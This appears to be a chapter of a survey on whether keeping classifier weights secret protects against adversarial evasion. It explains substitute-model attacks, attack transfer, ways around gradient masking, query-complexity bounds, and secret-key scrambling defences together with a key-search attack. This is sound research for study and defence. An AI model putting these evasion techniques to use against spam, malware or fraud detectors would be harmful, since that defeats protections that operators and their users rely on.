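In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built substitute models without access to the target's training data. Their attacker starts with about a hundred images of the kind the target classifies, has the target label them, and trains a first substitute on those labels. The attacker then alters each image slightly in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for its label, and has the target label the new images too. These images show more about where the target's labels change than random ones would. When Papernot and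 colleagues tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The attacker can slow this growth by altering only a random selection of the images in later rounds. The attacker then uses the finished substitute's gradients to create the evading images and submits them to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on three commercial services that automatically trained models on data that customers uploaded. They uploaded MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and could not see the model each service built. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table shows the share of 10,000 altered digits that the Amazon and Google models misclassified.

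| Service | Type of substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 queries | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Amazon | neural network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Google | logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |
| Google | neural network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |

The results for 2,000 queries are sometimes better than those for 6,400 because they use the slower-growing collection and another refinement. After training the substitute, the attacker can use it to alter any number of digits, so the average number of queries per evading image is far below one. HopSkipJump has to start again for every image.

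Against the online service MetaMind, the best substitute model, trained to imitate the target, produced images that the target misread 84.24% of the time. Another substitute, whose training started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, read only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the images made with it fooled the target. In a separate test on traffic signs, images made with a substitute that was 60% accurate fooled the target about as often as, or more often than, images made with two substitutes that were 71% accurate. A poor copy can therefore be good enough for evasion, although it would be useless to a competitor who wanted to steal the model.

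Papernot and colleagues used real services, but instead of the companies' own detectors, they attacked models they had ordered for the experiment, on a task that researchers regard as easy. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a form of logistic regression, which helps explain why the logistic-regression substitute succeeded. A change of 0.3 is also large enough that people can see it, though they can still read the digits.

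### When an attack transfers

Some attackers have no access to the target at all. Researchers sometimes call this setting "zero-knowledge", although the attacker usually knows what the model is for and has some suitable data (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*). In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied the setting by training the target and the substitute on separate examples and sending the target no queries during the attack.

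Their explanation treats the target's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, as a straight slope around the input. If the attacker moves a distance $d$ in the direction that looks best on the substitute, the target's loss rises by about

$$d\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\|g\|$ is the steepness of the target's slope at that input and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker would have an angle of zero and get the full effect.

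Suppose an attacker wants to evade filter A but has filter B, with weights (4, 0.5, 3) and a threshold of 9. The cosine of the angle between the two filters' weight vectors is 0.87. To get the original input (3, 2, 1) past B, the attacker must move it 1.39 in the direction that lowers B's score fastest. This lowers A's score from 17 to 11.5, so A still flags the input. Continuing in the same direction to a distance of 1.76 gets it past A. That is about 15% farther than the 1.53 needed by an attacker who knows A's weights. However, the attacker has to go well past B's boundary and cannot tell from B alone how far to go.

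Inputs that barely fool the substitute model are less likely to fool the hidden model too. In one of the digit tests by Papernot and colleagues, 22% of altered images transferred when the attack changed pixels by up to 0.25, compared with 85% at 0.5. Demontis and colleagues therefore have their attacker push each input as far into the substitute's wrong class as the permitted distance allows.

The target's slope affects how easily it can be evaded, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Simpler models, which fit their training data less closely, tend to have gentler slopes than more complex models of the same type. Demontis and colleagues found them harder to evade in both white-box and black-box tests. A simpler model has this protection even if its parameters are public.

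A simple model is usually the better choice for the attacker, too. A complex substitute's loss surface has many small dips and peaks that depend on its particular training examples, so an attack may exploit one that the target does not share. When Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, attacks built on the simpler substitutes transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the attacker's training data.

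An attacker can follow this advice but cannot calculate the angle θ, because that requires the target's gradient. Keeping the parameters secret therefore leaves the attacker unsure which substitute will work. If the operator lets the attacker see the target's output, a single query can show whether a particular input has transferred.

Transfer is less reliable when the substitute and the target have different architectures. In a test at a pixel change of 0.4, Papernot and colleagues found that images from a substitute with the target's architecture transferred 76% of the time, while images from substitutes with eight other architectures transferred between 43% and 66% of the time. They call the effect limited, and it shrank when they allowed larger changes, but hiding the architecture does give an operator some protection at a change of 0.4.

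Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, are harder to imitate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every technique studied except decision trees. In one comparison by Papernot and colleagues, the substitutes agreed with a tree on 34% to 63% of test digits and with the other types of target on 65% to 89%.

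Tree-based detectors can still be evaded. Demontis and colleagues also attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. On digits, small changes spread over the whole image fooled them easily. For example, one tree tested whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On Android malware, where the attack could add at most 30 features to an app, random forests held up much better because so few changes seldom affect all the trees. Whether an attack transfers depends on what the attacker can change as well as on the two models. The successful Android attacks changed only lists of features and did not produce working apps.

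These measurements come from small datasets and models that are several years old, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to current detectors. The formula is more general, but it assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input. This approximation works best for small changes or for models whose loss curves little, and a successful transfer attack often needs large changes.

### Masked gradients are a different defence

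Hiding the parameters stops an attacker from calculating the gradient. A defender can also publish the parameters but make the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. The attacker can then calculate the gradient near an input, but the result is zero, random or wrong.

Defensive distillation, a defence proposed in 2016, accidentally hides the gradient that some attacks use. Its training method makes a network's internal scores larger in use by a factor called the temperature. If an ordinary network's scores for two classes differ by 5, the leading class has a probability of 99.3%. At a temperature of 100, the difference becomes 500 and the computer rounds the probability to exactly 100%. A tiny change to the input does not alter that figure, so the calculated gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input.

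Defensive distillation at first seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks that used a network's output probabilities from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But the rate returned to nearly 100% when attackers used the network's internal scores instead. Brendel and colleagues then attacked distilled networks using only the final label. The changes they needed to make to the images were about 8% larger than for an ordinary network on handwritten digits and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues, four of whom had helped to devise defensive distillation, defeated the defence by designing their attacks on a substitute network. This worked because the substitute was not distilled and had useful gradients.

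Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found gradient masking in seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine had claimed that their defences could withstand attackers who knew the weights. Athalye and colleagues overcame six of the seven completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defence's designers had set.

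Some of these defences clean up an image with a step $h$ that has no usable slope before they pass it to the network $f$. Because $h$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run the whole defence normally but leave $h$ out when calculating the slope:

$$\nabla_x f(h(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=h(x)}$$

The resulting slope is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. Other defences alter the image at random, which changes the slope from one run to the next, so the attacker averages the slope over many runs. A third group of defences runs a long chain of calculations in which the slope shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker avoids the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of different variables.

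Masking the gradient and hiding the weights both deprive the attacker of the gradient but leave the decision boundary where it was. Every evading input still exists, and the smallest change that evades the classifier is the same size. HopSkipJump does not need the gradient, because it estimates a direction from the points where the classifier's decision changes. Using both defenses therefore gives little protection against it beyond forcing the attacker to make queries. On a distilled digit classifier, Chen and colleagues succeeded with HopSkipJump on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, changing no pixel by more than 0.3.

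Randomness can protect a classifier slightly more than masking the gradient alone, because it also makes decisions near the boundary unreliable. HopSkipJump became unstable against a defence that takes a majority vote over random variations of each image, so Chen and colleagues had to make its bisection coarser. The attack still succeeded on 82% of digits with 2,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator could also hinder decision-query attacks by limiting queries near the boundary or by answering "unknown" when the network is unsure.

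Masking can also distort measurements of how much secrecy protects a network. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and do whatever a black-box attacker does, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning that the white-box attack is not making good use of the weights. In the substitute experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained a target to resist pixel changes of up to 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Their white-box attack fooled it 10% of the time, and the same attack through a substitute fooled it 39% of the time. Hiding the weights did not make the network less safe, because a better white-box attack would have fooled it at least as often as the substitute attack did.

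A defender has to move the boundary to remove evading inputs. Adversarial training tries to do this by creating evading inputs during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. When Papernot and colleagues trained their target against changes of 0.3, the share of images that transferred at that size fell to 1.3%. Even with 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11% of digits against another adversarially trained network. This was close to the best white-box results, so publishing that network's weights would have done little to weaken it. Adversarial training gave much weaker protection on colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues list an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified only 47% of images correctly under a white-box attack.

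## How much protection secrecy adds

The adversarially trained digit network illustrates that secrecy can matter only where an attacker with the weights does much better than one without them. One way to measure this advantage is to count how many queries an attacker without the weights needs to do as well as one who has them.

### Queries as a scale

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale. An attacker with unlimited queries would know how the classifier labels every input, which is as useful for evasion as having the weights. Attackers with fewer queries fall in between.

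Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of inputs, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training sample and any random choices made during training. An attacker who also had those could repeat the training and would need no queries, just as anyone with a naive Bayes filter's exact training data could work out its weights.

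The attacker makes up to $q$ decision queries and must then commit to a rule $p$, which states how to change every possible input by at most a distance $r$. Let $R(f,p)$ be the share of inputs that classifier $f$ gets wrong once the rule has changed them. Let $R^*(f)$ be the share that a white-box attacker could make it get wrong with changes of the same size. The attacker succeeds if

$$R(f,p)\ge\tfrac12 R^*(f)$$

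The query complexity is the smallest number of queries, $q$, that gives some attacker a 99% chance of success over random draws of the training sample.

Głuch and Urbanke's main theorem is a lower bound on this number. Suppose we list every classifier that training could produce, weighted by its probability, and look for the single rule that succeeds against the largest share of them. If that share is $s$ and the attacker may fail with probability κ, then

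$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

The bound follows from counting. The answers to $q$ yes-or-no queries can form at most $2^q$ patterns, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ rules. Each rule works against at most a share $s$ of the classifiers, and together the rules have to cover a share of at least $1 - \kappa$, so $2^q s \ge 1 - \kappa$.

Suppose no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, and the attacker must succeed at least 99% of the time. With 19 queries the attacker has at most 524,288 rules, which cover at most about 52% of the classifiers. With 20 queries the attacker can have up to 1,048,576 rules, which could be enough. The attacker therefore needs at least 20 queries, and may need many more if the answers don't split the candidates evenly.

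This is why varied decision boundaries help the defender. If training produces nearly the same boundary whatever sample it uses, one evasion rule works against most of the possible classifiers, and the lower bound on the queries an attacker needs nearly disappears. A rule that evades half of them reduces the bound to one query. Transferring an attack from a substitute model can have this effect.

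However, the bound grows slowly as the classifiers become more varied. It is 20 queries if the best rule works against one classifier in a million, and only 40 if that rule works against one in a trillion. For the theorem to guarantee 1,000 queries, no rule could work against more than about one classifier in $10^{301}$.

### Classifiers with varied boundaries

A nearest-neighbour classifier can have this much variety. It gives each input the label of the closest training example, so each part of its boundary depends only on the examples nearby. Głuch and Urbanke study it on points spread along two parallel lines, one for each class, where the attacker may move a point by a tenth of the distance between the lines.

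Such a small move can change the classification only where a stretch of one line contains no training examples, so that examples on the other line are closer. The stretch has to be about 1.8 times as long as the distance between the lines. These gaps fall at random, and the attacker learns almost nothing about distant gaps from a query in one place. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to $m$, the number of training examples. Their proof requires the attacker to reach a fixed share of the white-box error rate, and that share must be close enough to the full rate. The proof may therefore not cover an attacker who needs only half.

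If the learner had separated the two classes with a straight line instead, two bisections would locate two points on the boundary, which determine the whole line, however large the training sample. A support vector machine trained on enough examples would put its line midway between the classes, too far from either for any permitted change to move an input across it. Its query complexity would be zero because no evading inputs would exist. Both very weak and very strong classifiers can therefore have low query complexity.

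Głuch and Urbanke have a weaker result for neural networks. They consider a small network that squares its internal values and has to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from those on a sphere of radius 1.3. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They prove that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to $D$, the number of features, but only for a simplified model in which the network's errors form one randomly placed cap on a sphere. They only conjecture that the network itself is at least as hard to attack. They also expect that an attacker could succeed with on the order of $D^2$ queries, because an ellipsoid has about that many free parameters, or roughly 125,000 for 500 features.

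Higher accuracy can also raise the bound. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, and a white-box attacker can raise this to η, the attacker needs at least

$$\log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

queries. Here $C$ limits how much likelier training is to get any particular input wrong than the average input. Earlier experiments with a 500-feature network on the two spheres estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$, although changes of about 0.18 could make it err on half of all inputs. If $C$ is 1, this extraordinary accuracy guarantees just 64 queries.

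Query bounds proportional to the training sample size $m$ or the number of features seldom stop an automated attacker. At the rate Google's image service allowed in 2019, a million queries would take a little over nine hours. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, but an operator has to collect twice as much training data to double a bound proportional to $m$. These bounds protect a classifier mainly when the attacker loses something with each query, such as an account that gets flagged or a working malware file.

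Głuch and Urbanke also show that an operator can raise the query complexity of any classifier by adding randomness, while at most doubling its error rate. The guarantee is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{distance between the classes}}{\sqrt{D}\,r}$$

For a photograph with 150,528 features, √D is 388. Ignoring constant factors, we can guarantee that an attacker needs even ten queries only if the attacker's changes are smaller than 1/3,880 of the distance between the classes.

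### A rule for every input or one input that works

A spammer can succeed without a rule that works on half of all vulnerable messages. On the two parallel lines, an attacker who wants only one misclassified point can probe along a line and stop at the first gap. The number of queries this takes depends on how common gaps are. Lengthening the lines to hold more training examples does not make gaps rarer, so the number of queries needed for one success does not grow with $m$, unlike the number needed for a general rule.

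Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the number of queries needed to attack a given point is also worth studying. They chose their goal to match substitute attacks, in which an attacker trains one copy of the classifier and can use it to disguise any number of inputs. Their bounds are therefore more relevant to an attacker who plans many different evasions than to one who can send the same disguised message a million times.

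Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an attacker that is given a list of inputs and must find an evading version of every input that has one within the permitted range. They call the attacker perfect if it succeeds on every such input, and efficient if the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

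The difficulty depends on the permitted changes, as it did for convex classes. With an ℓ1 limit, checking the corners is again enough for a linear classifier. With an ℓ2 limit, no fixed number of queries is always enough, even with only two features, because the boundary may cut off a sliver of the permitted disc between the queried points. If the attacker accepts changes up to 1% larger, 23 queries evenly spaced around the larger disc are enough.

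Some very simple families of classifiers remain hopeless for an attacker even with this leeway. For example, a classifier that singles out one secret point in the plane gives an attacker as little information as a password check does.

Ashtiani and colleagues then show how a defender can use an attacker to learn a robust classifier. Suppose a family of classifiers has a perfect, efficient attacker who queries only points within the permitted range. The defender can run this attacker on the training data, add the queried points to the data, and train on the enlarged set as usual. Because the attacker makes only a constant number of queries per example, the defender needs only moderately more data than for ordinary learning. The proof assumes that some classifier in the family is already perfectly robust, and that a learner can reconstruct a suitable classifier in the family from a small subset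 of the training examples.

The theorem's contrapositive supports secrecy. If training a robust classifier takes far more data than training an ordinary one, then, under the same assumptions, no attacker can be both perfect and efficient. Hiding the parameters would therefore help most where the defender has the fewest alternatives. But the theorem doesn't cover attackers who miss some evading inputs, and a spammer has little reason to care about failing on one message in ten.

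### Hiding whether a model is defended

Transfer experiments measure more directly how much protection secrecy adds. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine transfer attacks using 181 image classifiers as targets or substitutes. Some were ordinary models, and others were published models that their developers had trained or modified to resist evasion. The table gives the average share of images that the targets misclassified. The defended substitute has middling robustness.

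| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when the substitute and target were either both defended or both undefended. Matching mattered most against undefended targets, where attacks lost most of their effect if the substitute was defended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate by 3.4 points with an undefended substitute and by 17.2 points with a defended one. Earlier tests used only undefended substitutes, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

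An operator might gain by not revealing whether a model is defended, because the attacker's better choice of substitute model depends on it. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker tries to raise the error rate and the operator tries to lower it. On ImageNet, the VNI-FGSM attack with an undefended substitute produced error rates of 58.16% on undefended targets and 30.01% on defended ones. With a defended substitute, the rates were 34.84% and 36.41%, respectively.

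If the operator announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended substitute and achieves an error rate of 36.41%. If the operator instead secretly picks an undefended model with a probability of 21.53%, either substitute gives the attacker an expected error rate of 36.07%. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues ran this comparison for each of nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure left the operator worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure left the operator no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

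These losses from disclosure are tiny, and smaller than the effect of choosing a different defended substitute. In the ImageNet example, replacing the moderately robust substitute with the least robust one lowers the attacker's error rate by about two points. Under the rules of the game, disclosure can never help the operator, because an operator who discloses must commit to one kind of model, while one who keeps the model secret can choose at random. The experiment could therefore only measure how large the loss was.

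This small benefit requires little secrecy. In a game of this kind, the operator could publish the probability of 21.53% and lose nothing, as long as the attacker did not know which of the two models was in use. An attacker who can submit several inputs could try to find out by preparing some with each kind of substitute and seeing which kind works better.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and they treat their result as a sign of a more general trade-off. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the attacker learns only whether a model is defended. It does not measure the effect of publishing the defence's name or the model's parameters, either of which could help an attacker far more.

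### Training a model that needs its secret

An operator who intends to keep the weights secret can train the model to resist attackers who don't have them. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) do this in *PubDef*, which defends against attackers who develop attacks on downloaded public models and hope they transfer. The paper assumes that these attackers lack the data or expertise to train their own model, and that the operator blocks them from sending many queries.

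Sitawarin and colleagues create the evading images before training, using three or four public models, rather than during training as in ordinary adversarial training. The images do not depend on the model being trained, so they can be reused. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training for 50 passes through the data takes about half as long as adversarial training.

They then attacked the model with 264 combinations of 11 methods and 24 public models, and counted only the most damaging combination. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models. The last two columns come from the Square attack, which uses the model's scores.

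| Model | No attack | Best transfer attack | 100 queries with scores | 1,000 queries with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

On ImageNet, PubDef correctly classified 78.6% of ordinary images and 63.0% under the best transfer attack. The adversarially trained model scored 63.0% and 36.2%. An undefended model correctly classified 80.4% of ordinary images and none under attack.

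In the row for the undefended model, the weights were hidden from the attacker, yet the best transfer attack left the model with no correct answers, so publishing the weights could not have made the result worse. Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended ImageNet models still got about 43% of images right on average, but they averaged over attacks and used a fixed set of substitute models, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues let the attacker pick the best combination. Secrecy can thus protect an ordinary model, but only if the attacker picks a poor substitute.

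PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, but when Sitawarin and colleagues gave the attacker the weights, a standard white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Hiding the weights therefore accounts for all of the accuracy that remained under transfer attacks. This is the clearest measured benefit of secret weights among these experiments. Secrecy helps here because the developers trained the model to resist the attacks that are still possible when the weights are secret.

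The defence also worked against attacks it was not trained on. Its CIFAR-10 model was trained on only four of the 264 combinations, and its accuracy was 1.7 points lower on the worst of the others. On ImageNet the drop was 7.6 points. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that attacks from public models are much more alike than researchers had assumed. The choice of training examples still mattered, since leaving out the public model trained to withstand blur, noise and similar corruption lowered accuracy by 31.7 points.

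Researchers also compared hiding which of several models was in use with training one model against more attacks. They trained four models, each against attacks from a different public model, and calculated the best random choice for both the operator and the attacker. The operator could expect 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four attacks was at least 90.4% accurate against each, and the operator had no need to hide which model it was.

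An attacker who can send queries can overcome much of PubDef's protection, as the last column of the table shows. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore combined PubDef with an existing defence that adds random noise. A small amount of noise raised accuracy after 1,000 queries from 8.8% to 75.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 92.6%. With the same noise, the adversarially trained model scored 76.5% after 1,000 queries and 85.2% on ordinary images, so PubDef's remaining advantage was mostly on ordinary images.

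An attacker could also train a private substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could collect suitable data, or have the target label it, and perhaps bypass the defence. Because the training method is public, this attacker could also build another PubDef model to practise on. None of these experiments tested that, but Fenaux and colleagues' finding about matching substitutes suggests that such a model would work better than an ordinary public one.

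### When secrecy makes the classifier less accurate

Some people adapt to a classifier without trying to cheat it. For example, people who would repay a loan may have to change their finances to meet a bank's rule before it will lend to them. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when applicants have to guess this rule.

Applicants in their model change their features if approval is worth the cost. The bank expects this and sets a stricter threshold, so that creditworthy applicants can reach it and others cannot. If the bank publishes its classifier $f$, applicants respond to $f$. If the bank hides it, they respond to an estimate $\hat f$ that they learn from other people's results. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the resulting increase in the bank's error rate,

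$$\text{price of opacity}=\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

where the first classifier in each pair is the one the bank uses and the second is the one that applicants respond to.

Suppose applicants deserve a loan if their true score is at least 0, and each will raise the score the bank sees by up to 2 points to get one. The bank sets its threshold at 2. If applicants know this, everyone who deserves a loan reaches the threshold and nobody else does. Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 1.9. Those with true scores between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 change nothing, so the bank rejects both groups.

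If true scores follow a standard bell curve, the bank now wrongly rejects 48% of all applicants, yet only 0.6% of the original scores fall between the real and imagined thresholds. The small error does so much harm because applicants aim for the imagined threshold and gather just below the real one. An error in the other direction does less harm. If applicants think the threshold is 2.1, only those with true scores between 0 and 0.1 give up, about 4% of the total.

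Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive if the share of people whose result changes under secrecy is more than twice the classifier's error rate when everyone knows it. Everyone whose result changes goes from approval to rejection. Some of these rejections correct mistaken approvals, but there cannot be more corrections than mistakes the classifier made when everyone knew it. If more than twice that many results change, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections.

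One experiment simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When applicants learned the rule from only a few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. When each applicant had 4,096 examples, secrecy still raised it by about four points. The labels came from Prosper's own risk grades. Because the responses were simulated, the figures depend on real applicants behaving the same way.

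Secrecy harms people who have few others to learn from. When applicants had few examples, the bank rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. Secrecy also does not reliably hide the rule from everyone else. In Germany, a data-donation project collected samples from the public to try to reverse-engineer the secret algorithm of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system.

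The price of opacity can also be negative, and Ghalme and colleagues give an example in which it stays negative no matter how much applicants learn. It is positive only when secrecy creates more errors than it corrects, which for a bank depends on which applicants fail to reach the threshold. They also find that a bank could handle secrecy well if it knew how applicants would estimate its rule, but hiding the rule forces the bank to guess how they will respond.

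By the same formula, secrecy usually helps a spam filter. If only spammers change their messages to get past the filter, every changed message that fails because the sender lacked information is correctly rejected, so the price of opacity cannot be positive. The case is less clear when legitimate senders adapt too, because knowing which words to avoid would help both a spammer and a charity whose newsletter keeps landing in spam folders.

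### Conditions for a measurable margin

An operator can estimate how much protection secrecy adds to a particular classifier by having two teams attack it. One team gets the weights, and the other gets only the access, money and time that real attackers are likely to have. Both teams may make the same changes to an input. The difference in their success rates is the estimate.

Secrecy adds protection only if attackers who have the weights succeed often and attackers who don't have them lack a substitute model that works nearly as well. The second condition is a strong assumption for image classifiers when similar models and training data are public. It is more plausible for a fraud detector trained on a bank's private records, although the experiments with PubDef and the 181 models did not include one.

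The operator also has to enforce a query limit that holds across all of an attacker's accounts. PubDef's margin on CIFAR-10 was 88.6 points against transfer from public models and 8.8 points against an attacker with 1,000 queries and access to scores. An operator who reports only the larger figure assumes that something else stops the queries.

Finally, the margin lasts only while the parameters stay secret. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 19.8 points more accuracy than adversarial training under transfer attacks, but it would lose all its accuracy if the parameters leaked. Suppose an adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy after a leak, the figure that Athalye and colleagues list for one such model under white-box attack. PubDef would then have the higher expected accuracy under attack only if the chance of a leak were below about 30%. This threshold is rough because the 47% comes from a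 different network, but an operator choosing between the two defences still needs to estimate the chance of a leak. It may be well below 30% for a model on a guarded server, but an operator who ships the model to customers' devices should plan on a leak.

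## Defences that add a secret key to the classifier

An operator whose weights leak has to train a new model and can't be sure that the new weights will stop the old attacks. Some researchers have therefore tried to give the classifier a key, a random secret that the operator draws separately from the weights. The operator could publish the method, and perhaps the weights too, and keep only the key secret.

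### Scrambling every input

The key usually controls how the system scrambles its inputs. The operator draws a key $k$, scrambles all the training images with it, and trains a network on the results. In use, the system scrambles each new image with the same key before classifying it, so the label of an image $x$ is

$$f_\theta(P_k(x))$$

where $P_k$ is the scrambling step and $f_\theta$ is the network. A white-box attack needs the gradient of the whole calculation, and an attacker who doesn't know $k$ can't compute it.

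Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, shuffled all 784 pixels of small greyscale images into a secret order. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label the classifier gives any input, but doesn't know the key or the values inside the network. They tested the shuffle on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing.

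Shuffling a whole image separates neighbouring pixels, which reduces accuracy on more complicated pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network with one secret shuffle misclassified 47% of unaltered images, compared with 21% for an ordinary network. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, reduced this loss of accuracy by adding up the outputs of several networks, each with its own key, and by using a gentler change than shuffling. Their system uses a standard transform to describe an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, then reverses the sign of some of the finer patterns according to the key and leaves the coarsest ones alone.

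AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divided each image into small square blocks and scrambled the values inside every block in the same way, without moving the blocks. They compared three kinds of scrambling. Pixel Shuffling reorders the values, Bit Flipping inverts a secret half of them so that bright becomes dark, and FFX Encryption replaces a secret half with the output of a cipher. Their attacker had the weights and the method, but neither the key nor any output the system produces with it.

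The table shows accuracy. For Taran and colleagues, the last column gives the worst result from three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. For AprilPyone and Kiya, it gives the result from PGD, an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps.

| Defence | Images | No key, no attack | Key, no attack | Key, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-image shuffle (2018) | MNIST | 99.0% | 97.0% | 85.5% |
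| One whole-image shuffle (2018) | Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| 25 networks, whole-image shuffles (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| 15 networks, sign reversals (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| FFX Encryption, 4 × 4 blocks (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| FFX Encryption, 4 × 4 blocks (2020) | ImageNet | 73.7% | 72.2% | 71.4% |

The same attacks fooled the networks without a key almost every time, and the keyed versions much less often. However, Taran and colleagues apparently created their altered images on an ordinary network and then fed them to the keyed one, so they tested whether attacks transfer from a network without a key. Their attacker is allowed to see the system's labels, but the attacks they ran didn't use them. Both papers leave attacks that work without gradients to future research.

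One of their experiments suggests that the key contributed little and that most of the protection in this test came from simply changing the images. They deleted a different fixed group of the finer wave patterns for each of three networks, instead of reversing signs. Nothing in this version was secret, yet its lowest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 72.9%, compared with 74.3% for three networks with secret sign reversals.

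### Why the number of keys is a poor measure

There are $n!$ ways to shuffle a block of $n$ values. A 4 × 4 block with three colours has 48 values, which gives

$$48!\approx1.2\times10^{61}$$

possible keys. A standard cipher, 128-bit AES, has about $3.4\times10^{38}$. For Bit Flipping, the key only selects which half of the values to invert, so the number is $\binom{48}{24}$, or about $3.2\times10^{13}$.

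Larger blocks have far more possible keys, but AprilPyone and Kiya's results on CIFAR-10 show that this can make little difference. Their attacker had the true weights and ran PGD with a wrong key. The success rates cover only images that the system had classified correctly.

| Block | Shuffling keys | Attack success | Flipping keys | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | $4.8\times10^{8}$ | 9.8% | 924 | 9.6% |
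| 4 × 4 | $1.2\times10^{61}$ | 3.3% | $3.2\times10^{13}$ | 4.6% |
| 8 × 8 | about $10^{356}$ | 4.0% | $3.6\times10^{56}$ | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 | about $10^{1884}$ | 3.4% | $4.5\times10^{229}$ | 99.0% |

Bit Flipping protected the classifier far less with $10^{229}$ possible keys than with 924, because images that the attacker made with a wrong key still fooled the classifier when it used the right one. For shuffling, blocks larger than 4 × 4 allowed more keys but gave no more protection, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.8% to 76.2%.

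Having a large number of possible keys protects only against guessing the exact key. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried a search that improves a wrong key step by step. The attacker starts with a random key, runs the network on 128 images, swaps two entries of the key, and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. A key with 48 entries has 1,128 possible swaps, so ten rounds test at most 11,280. Against 4 × 4 Bit Flipping, images made with the resulting key succeeded 77.8% of the time, because the attacker could use the network's accuracy to tell how close a key was to the correct one. The same search achieved only 3.7% against shuffling.

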